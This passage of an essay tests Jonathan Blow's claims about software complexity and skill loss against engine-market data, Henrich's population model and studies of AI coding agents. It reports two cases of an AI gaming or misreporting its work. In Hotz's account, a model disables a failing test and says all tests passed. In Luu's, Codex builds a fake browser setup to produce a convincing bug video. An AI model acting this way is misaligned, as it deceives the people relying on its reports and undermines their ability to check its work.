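Blow calls the Language Server Protocol, which Microsoft published in 2016, "pretty much the worst thing that I've ever heard of". Programmers expect an editor to show where a name was defined or what type of value it holds, which requires code specific to each language. With a separate plug-in for every combination, 10 editors and 20 languages need 10 × 20 = 200 plug-ins. Under the protocol, each language has one server program and each editor has one client that sends it requests in a standard format, so the total falls to 10 + 20 = 30 programs.

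Blow replies that an ordinary library, loaded into the editor, could provide the same information. He says looking up a name is an ordinary request that programs have always made. Running a server turns one program into a distributed system, whose parts can crash separately or hold conflicting versions of a file. If programmers did this for every task, he argues, servers would depend on other servers and the result would be a disaster.

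The saving comes from agreeing on a standard set of questions, and 20 libraries with a standard interface would achieve it too, so the arithmetic doesn't refute Blow. Separate programs have other advantages. People who write tools for a language such as Java or Go like to write them in that language, and it is awkward to load tools written in different languages into one editor. If a server crashes, the editor and any unsaved work survive. The drawback is that the server keeps its own copy of every open file and the editor has to report each change, which is the kind of divided state Blow dislikes.

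The disaster has not come, although users complain that some servers are slow and use a lot of memory. Emacs, the editor that cut Blow's files in half, has included support for the protocol since 2023. This layer has also made it possible for anyone who writes a new editor to support dozens of languages at once, and the inventor of a small language doesn't have to wait for the makers of each editor to add support for it. Users of Jai, for example, have written a language server for it.

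### How complexity speeds the loss

Blow thinks complexity also makes it harder to pass on whatever skill remains. As a system grows, each person working on it knows a smaller share of it, so they understand the whole less well and have less to teach their successors.

He also thinks deep knowledge gives way to trivia. His example of deep knowledge is cache coherency, the way processor cores keep their separate copies of memory consistent. Understanding it helps programmers write fast code for many kinds of processor. His example of trivia is knowing which panel setting to change when an image displays wrongly in Unity, a setting that mysteriously changes back a few weeks later. This knowledge is useless elsewhere and out of date within six months.

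Finally, good answers become hard to find among the bad ones. The harder something is to understand, the fewer people make the effort, and the more likely a search or a teacher is to give a wrong answer.

But game programmers had to learn trivia around 1990 too, such as the quirks of each brand of sound card and how to squeeze a program into 640 kilobytes of memory. Abstraction layers have since made that knowledge unnecessary. There is better evidence that programmers copy bad answers. In 2017 Felix Fischer and colleagues studied 1.3 million Android apps and found security-related code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in 15% of them. Nearly all of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet from the site.

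Blow concludes that complexity has a limit, although people behave as if it had none. A very good engineer may be able to hold a complicated system in his head, but when he quits he can't explain all of it to his replacement. A society can therefore sustain less complexity over time than its best engineers can handle today.

This argument works for a system that one person must understand as a whole. But the Linux kernel has about 40 million lines of code, far more than any one person can understand, and a changing group of thousands has maintained it since 1991. They can do this because they divide it into parts that one maintainer can understand and pass on. Blow's limit applies to each part, so its effect depends a great deal on how well people have divided the system.

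### Who will write the engines

Blow makes his most specific prediction about his own industry. He doesn't mind if a studio builds its game by plugging short scripts into the Unity engine, which is quicker, but he argues that if every studio does so, nobody will learn to write an engine. The makers of Unity and Unreal originally hired people from game companies that wrote their own engines, and he asks where they will find staff once those companies stop. He expects that there will eventually be too few people to build a competing engine, and perhaps too few to maintain the existing ones.

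Custom engines have declined. VG Insights' *The Big Game Engine Report of 2025* (2025) estimates their share of new games on Steam, the main store for PC games, at 71% in 2012, 26% in 2019 and 13% in 2024. Their share of copies sold fell more slowly, from 60% in 2019 to 42% in 2024, because many of the biggest games still use them. For *How's PC game engine usage changing*, Simon Carless scanned the files of more than 33,000 games and found that the share with no obvious engine fell from 27% in 2017 to 13% in 2025. Most of the decline happened before Blow spoke, so this part of his prediction was fairly safe.

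Studios often switch engines because of hiring. The studio behind *Halo*, Microsoft's series of science-fiction shooters, had its own engine, Slipspace. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that much of its code dated from the early 2000s and that the studio relied on contractors, who had to leave after 18 months under Microsoft's rules. 80 Level's *343 Industries Drops Slipspace, Chooses Unreal Engine Instead* links the decision to drop Slipspace to layoffs and the departure of the engine's lead. When Xbox (2024) announced the move to Unreal, it named recruiting as one reason, since new staff took time to become productive. This is close to what Blow describes, though the studio's employment practices caused much of the problem.

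CD Projekt, the maker of *The Witcher*, gave up its engine too. PC Gamer's *CD Projekt's switch to Unreal wasn't motivated by Cyberpunk 2077's rough launch* quotes the studio's head of technology denying that the engine was bad. But in Sports Illustrated's *What Unreal Engine means for the next Cyberpunk and The Witcher games*, a CD Projekt director says the studio had "almost started from scratch" every time, and that institutional knowledge is in people's minds. With Unreal, the studio can hire people worldwide who already know the tools. As more studios switch, students have more reason to learn Unreal, which encourages other studios to switch.

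The shortage of engine programmers has not appeared. *Gaming Layoffs Top 3,700 in 2026* (2026) reports that Epic, the maker of Unreal, cut 1,000 jobs this year, which does not look like a company that can't find staff. (It might still struggle to replace its best engineers.)

New competitors have also appeared. Godot, a free engine, grew from 0.9% of the games Carless scanned for 2020 to 7.1% for 2025. Anyone can read and change its code, and hundreds of people contribute to each major release, so the project also trains engine programmers. In July 2026, 3DM's *前虚幻引擎资深开发者公开野心计划 招募人材开发全新引擎* (2026) reported that Sjoerd De Jong, who had just left Epic after 12 years, was recruiting people to build an alternative to Unreal. GRYOnline.pl's *Weterani z Epic Games tworzą nowy silnik* adds that he wants to avoid overloading the engine with options, an aim Blow would like. But De Jong has worked with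 Unreal since the 1990s, so his project doesn't show that younger developers could do the same. PCGURU's *Bye-bye Unreal Engine* (2026) reports a claim by another veteran, Mark Kern, who led the team behind the original *World of Warcraft*. He says his team used AI to replace Unreal with its own engine in six months.

So far, studios that depend on a few engines have had more trouble with prices than with software decay. In 2023 Unity announced a fee for each installation of a game, and cancelled it a year later after developers protested.

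### How many learners a skill needs

Blow never says how many experts are enough to sustain a skill. Anthropologists have a model that gives a number, though he does not use it in the talk. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Joseph Henrich (2004) argues that Tasmania had such simple technology when Europeans arrived because the island had too few people to learn from. Rising seas had cut it off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its people had only about two dozen kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. Earlier Tasmanians had made bone tools, but these disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

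In his model, N people all try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than their teacher, typically by an amount α. The copies vary, with a spread of β, so a lucky few do better than the teacher, and one of them becomes the next teacher. The larger the group, the better its best member is likely to be. With the probability distribution Henrich uses, the best of N people exceeds the average by β ln N, while the average copy falls short of the teacher by α − 0.577β. Subtracting the shortfall from the advantage gives the change from one generation to the next:

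Change in mean skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The skill survives if this is at least zero, which requires N to be at least e^(α/β − 0.577). A skill with an α/β of 8 needs about 1,700 learners, and one with an α/β of 10 needs about 12,400. Henrich puts the number of learners in Tasmania at 800 to 1,000, enough to sustain skills with an α/β of up to about 7.4. Simple skills could therefore survive or even improve, as Tasmanian stone tools did, while harder ones faded. People might reinvent a lost skill many times, but it would fade again.

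The model makes Blow's argument more precise. Complexity makes a skill harder to copy, which raises α, and abstraction layers reduce N because fewer people practice the skill. N learners can sustain a ratio of at most 0.577 + ln N, which limits how complex the skill can be. Having ten times as many learners raises this limit by only 2.3.

Still, the numbers are not obviously alarming. The world has more than 25 million programmers. If one in a hundred works close to the machine, there are 250,000 learners, about 20 times as many as a ratio of 10 requires. Nobody seems to have measured the ratio for a programming skill, so the number of learners needed could be much higher or lower. N also includes only people who can learn from the best practitioner. If 200 people work on an engine that their company keeps secret, they can sustain a ratio of only 5.9. The model therefore suggests more danger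 for an engine like Slipspace than for programming as a whole.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that the model's result depends on everyone copying the best person. If people copy only their parents, or do what most others do, a larger population doesn't help. In small societies, children seem to learn mainly from their parents. The model also doesn't allow for the possibility that people who are losing a skill could practice more.

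The evidence linking population size to tool complexity is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that larger populations had more complex tools in a sample of 40 farming and herding societies. But *Expanding the causal menu* cites a later review in which more than two-thirds of the tests failed to support the link. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts tool complexity better than population size does.

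Programmers probably fit the assumption about copying better than Tasmanians did, because they can look up the work of the best people in their field. But if Blow is right that good answers are hard to find among bad ones, programmers may not know whom to copy, and having so many of them would help less. The point about practice weakens his argument, since anyone with a laptop can practice writing an engine and loses only time if it fails.

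### Specialists and written records

The model partly supports the programmers who objected that specialists could look after the low-level work, since it requires only that enough people learn, not everyone. Specialists can also train their own successors. FFmpeg, free software that handles much of the internet's video, still relies on hand-written assembly for speed, and in 2025 its developers published free lessons for newcomers. That gives them an advantage over the Bronze Age scribes, whose schools depended on a palace or temple.

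Programmers also have written records, which the Tasmanians did not. Anyone can make a perfect copy of a program, and textbooks explain how to write a compiler or an operating system. But copying a program is easier than understanding it. In 1985 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur described a team that took over another team's compiler, with full documentation and advice from the original team. The new team still proposed changes that would have ruined the design, and the original team spotted the problem at once. Later programmers, who could no longer ask the original team, did ruin it. Naur concluded that the important knowledge was in the programmers' heads and that documentation could not fully replace it.

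The American nuclear weapons program had a similar problem with Fogbank, a secret material used in warheads. The program made Fogbank until the 1980s and needed more around 2000. By then few records of the process remained, and nearly all the people who knew it had left. New staff followed the old method and failed. They eventually discovered that the process depended on an impurity in the original ingredients, which modern purification was removing. The original workers had never known this, so they could not have written it down. Recovering the process took years and cost tens of millions of dollars, and was possible because the program still had people who understood the chemistry.

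## Blow on AI-generated code, and what the evidence shows

In 2019 Blow expected someone to object that artificial intelligence proved software was advancing. His example was AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. Blow agreed that machine learning algorithms had "legitimately gotten better", but he gave much of the credit to hardware, since it was hard to imagine training AlphaGo on computers from 20 years before. He also thought the advance was small compared with everything else computers run. He said that in a phone app that alters a photo of your face, the machine learning part is simple once you understand the math, but the code that loads the picture and responds to the user is huge and "kind of falling apart".

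The clever part can indeed be small. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published about 700 lines of C that run a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and code and can write both. But the improvement has spread beyond that part, which Blow did not expect. LLMs now write much of the huge, complicated code around them, often as coding agents, which write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input.

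### What Blow has said about LLMs

In March 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thanked the people who had written complex software "character-by-character" and said it was already difficult to remember how much effort it took. Blow replied that this was "such a completely different reality from where I live" that he found it difficult to say anything meaningful about it. *Grief and the AI Split* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the exchange alongside other programmers' reactions to AI.

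At the time, Blow was finishing *Order of the Sinking Star*, which came out that October after a team of about ten had worked on it for more than ten years. *How Thekla created Order of the Sinking Star with 1,500 puzzles* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that Blow is not a fan of AI, even if it could help him port the game to another platform. The wording is the reporter's, but it fits the talk, in which Blow blames the makers of operating systems for making porting hard. An AI that ported the game would save labor but leave the incompatibilities in place. Blow has instead tried to make programming by hand more pleasant. He says in MonsterVine's *Order of the Sinking Star Interview* that Jai made it "a lot more fun", partly because he could try out changes quickly.

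The axiom, a user of the social network Damus, gives a more detailed second-hand account of Blow's view. According to the axiom, Blow thinks LLMs will never make really good software because they just produce words, whereas AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned chess by playing against itself. The axiom also says Blow thinks an AI that learned programming that way could write perfect assembly, and nobody would need human programmers any more. If this account is accurate, Blow accepts that a machine could program but objects to the kind of AI that companies are building.

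Another user answered that Blow probably hadn't tried the latest models. The contrast with AlphaZero has also weakened, because AI companies now train models partly by trial and error on programming problems, rewarding code that passes tests. But programming still differs from chess, where the rules determine who has won, because no test can show whether a program is simple or whether somebody else will be able to change it.

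None of these remarks mentions the 2019 talk. What the talk implies about coding agents is therefore an inference, though not a difficult one.

### The skill needed to check the work

Blow accepted that programmers stopped writing most of their assembly once compilers did it. A compiler follows fixed rules and very rarely makes a mistake, so hardly anyone needs to read its output. An AI agent can produce different code each time for the same request, and some of that code is wrong. Somebody has to check it, which takes the skill that the agent lets people stop practicing. In 1983, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem among operators of automated factories.

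Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how AI assistance affects learning in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a trial that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026. They asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete two tasks using Trio, an unfamiliar Python library. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

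The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to work out what caused them. Among those with AI, people who had the assistant write all the code scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65% or more. These groups were small, and people chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been more curious to begin with.

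The trial covers a single session with a chat assistant, and the participants may have learned more about Trio later. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to have a larger effect because agents leave the programmer less to do.

Evidence that experts lose skills they already have comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced it and in 22.4% afterward. The comparison was not randomized, so something else may have caused the drop, but Blow's idea of a loss of capability predicts this pattern.

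### From slower to faster

The best-known test of whether AI saves programmers time comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *LLMs Can't Code*, a blog post from September 2025, quotes its findings at length. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and two Claude models from Anthropic.

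The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, but afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and lost time reviewing and cleaning up the code. One of them wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the changes away and did it by hand.

*LLMs Can't Code* also describes a programmer, Mike Judge, who timed his own work and was 21% slower with AI, though he had too few tasks to be sure. He looked for the surge in new phone apps, Steam games and code repositories that a big rise in productivity should produce, and didn't find one.

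The developers' mistake about their own speed supports Blow's argument more than any other result. He had complained that programmers assume a higher level of abstraction makes them more productive, and these experts could not tell that a tool was slowing them down.

METR's finding of a slowdown is now out of date. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI tools, quotes Karpathy as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Karpathy meant December 2025, five months after METR published its results.

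METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought the real savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were dropping out. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. In February 2026 METR announced it would change the trial's design. Developers may refuse to work without AI because it is very good or because they have lost the habit of working without it, and the trial doesn't show which.

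Later models do much more on their own. Willison had not touched pwasm, his program for running WebAssembly (a compact code format used in web browsers), since January 2026. He then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to assess and improve it. After 42 sets of changes, made with very little further prompting, pwasm handled almost all of the WebAssembly specification. Willison still labeled it an early test version and wrote that he wouldn't trust it at all.

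### More code than anyone has read

AI can write code faster than the people responsible for it can check it, even when the code works. Willison (2025) quotes the programmer Simon Højberg, who says that colleagues reviewing AI-written code have become the first layer of quality control instead of one of the last. He says they find functions that nothing calls and references to libraries that don't exist, in code that its supposed author has only skimmed. Willison (2025) also kept hearing of junior engineers who left giant, untested changes for coworkers or open-source volunteers to review.

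This could harm the transfer of knowledge between generations more than it harms the code. Review is one of the main ways senior programmers teach junior ones. If the junior programmer didn't write the code, he can paste the reviewer's comments into the agent and learn nothing from them.

There may also be fewer juniors to teach. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom probably explain part of the fall.

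George Hotz, who became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone, reached a view close to Blow's. According to The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly…"*, he spent six months testing these tools, partly on his machine learning library, tinygrad. He was once optimistic about LLMs, but he now thinks that they produce prototypes quickly and fail on the details, and that their mistakes are getting "harder and harder to detect". In one of his examples, a model disables a failing test and then reports that all tests passed. He expects large organizations to suffer most, because their weaker programmers won't notice the mistakes.

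Hotz describes his experience and gives no measurements, but some enthusiasts describe the code in similar terms. Karpathy, who says agents can make a programmer far more than ten times as productive, also said on a podcast that their code is "very bloaty", full of copied passages and brittle abstractions. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI developer who posts as roon expects AI's mistakes to bring down entire systems now and then, and thinks people will eventually find and fix the mistakes.

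### What agents do well

Dan Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, disputes the assumption that a person must read code for it to be reliable. He spent the first decade of his career at Centaur, a small processor maker that did not review code by default. The company had about 20 designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines that ran tests around the clock. Most of the machines generated new random inputs and checked whether the design handled them correctly, a method called fuzzing. Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

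Agents make this kind of testing much less work. Luu persuaded other programmers to try it, and they found bugs almost at once. Two of them found faults in their own code, the major web browsers and the HTML specification. One of Luu's own pipelines takes a customer's complaint and produces a proposed fix and a test to catch the bug if it returns.

But Luu also says that the tests LLMs write by default are poor, and that as of June 2026 the fuzzers they write miss basic things that a person would cover even in a hurry. In 2025 he asked OpenAI's Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. It produced a convincing video of the bug appearing after a particular change, but he discovered that the video came from an artificial browser setup built to fake the result. Luu gets good work out of agents because he learned at Centaur what good testing looks like, so his success is partly an example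 of generational transfer.

Luu also has an earlier record to compare against, which Blow's bug diary lacked. About a decade ago, he wrote down the bugs he met in an arbitrary week, and he says he runs into more now. He gives no new count, so this is an impression, but he thinks software "seems to be lower quality than ever" even though he is enthusiastic about agents.

The most impressive example of scale comes from Paul Dix, co-founder of the database company InfluxData. He points to a million-line program that AI wrote and then refined over a couple of months, and that now runs reliably on millions of developers' machines. Willison (2026), who quotes him, files the remark under Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Skeptics had said the job was easy because the AI was translating existing code into another language and could compare the results with the original. Dix thinks this underrates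 the achievement, and that AI can produce highly complex software whenever people give it direction and a way to check the result.

Agents can handle low-level programming too. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents write a C compiler, largely unsupervised. The 100,000-line compiler cost about $20,000 and could compile the Linux kernel. The machine code it produced was slower than code from GCC, a standard free compiler, even with GCC's optimizations turned off. That speed would not satisfy Blow, but few human programmers could have written the compiler.

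For the C compiler, Bun and Willison's WebAssembly project, people had already settled the correct behavior in a working program, a set of tests or a detailed specification. Agents are less proven where nobody has done this. But tests may pass on knowledge better than the documentation that proved inadequate for Naur's second team, because an agent or a new employee can run them and see at once that a change has broken something.

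LLMs might also preserve the low-level knowledge that Blow worries about. They are trained on manuals, textbooks and source code, and can explain cache coherency or an old assembly program to anyone who asks. In Henrich's model, giving everyone a better teacher would make a skill easier to copy, so a smaller group of learners could sustain it. In Colwell's story, an LLM reviewing the young chip designers' work could have flagged the packaging problem without being asked about it.

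This store of knowledge needs new material, though. Much of the programming knowledge in LLMs came from people answering each other's questions in public, and by the end of 2025 the number of new questions on Stack Overflow had fallen by more than 90% from its peak. Nobody can train a model on unwritten knowledge, either.

Agents could also help with Blow's main remedy by making it easy to rewrite code until it is simple. A programmer can ask for 300 lines that do exactly what he needs instead of installing a large library. But he has to want the simpler version and recognize it, which requires the taste that Blow says programmers need. Agents also weaken the incentive to simplify. If an agent can deal with Microsoft's vswhere, fewer people will get angry enough to write a shorter replacement, as Blow did.

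John Carmack doubts that losing the old skills matters. He recalls translating his first games into machine code by hand, work that progress has made "as irrelevant as chariot wheel maintenance" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He expects AI to let the best developers achieve more and small teams do work that once took large ones. But Carmack learned how the machine works before he stopped needing to write machine code, and it is unclear what happens to people who never learn it.

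Some programmers who admire Blow think he is badly placed to judge AI because he works on unusually hard problems and finds even C++ and Rust inadequate. They point out that plenty of profitable businesses run on terrible code written by people, and that LLMs already write better code than much of it. CM Harrington writes in Tsai's collection that most software development "was slop before AI". This argument is a good reason to use agents for ordinary business software, particularly programs that a company will replace in a few years. It is less persuasive for code that has to last, because bad code makes every later change slower and riskier.

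### If the models went away

Blow said in the talk that if countries cut each other off from the internet, programmers would produce less code because they could no longer use Stack Overflow to work out what to copy and paste. AI coding agents do far more of the work than Stack Overflow did, so losing them would reduce programmers' output more. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the web's traffic, left many users unable to reach ChatGPT and Claude for several hours.

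Blow also imagined China refusing to sell anyone processors. Something like the reverse happened in 2022, when the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic also barred companies under Chinese control from using its models. Chinese companies nevertheless built strong models and let anyone download many of them. In November 2026 Willison was running one, Qwen 3.8, on his laptop. A model like this is weaker than the leading agents, but it works without an internet connection, and programming languages change slowly enough that it should stay useful for years.

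The chips would be harder to replace. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, mostly in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A war or blockade in Taiwan would disrupt all of computing, whether or not programmers used AI. Existing chips would keep working for years, so people would have time to adapt.

Heavy reliance on agents would make adapting harder, because fewer people would have kept up their programming skills and there would be much more code to maintain. If agents had written a million lines of code that nobody had read, the people who took it over would have no original programmers to ask.

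Aviation has faced a milder form of this problem. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, because it worried that constant autopilot use was eroding their skills. A software team could do much the same by fixing some of its bugs without an agent.
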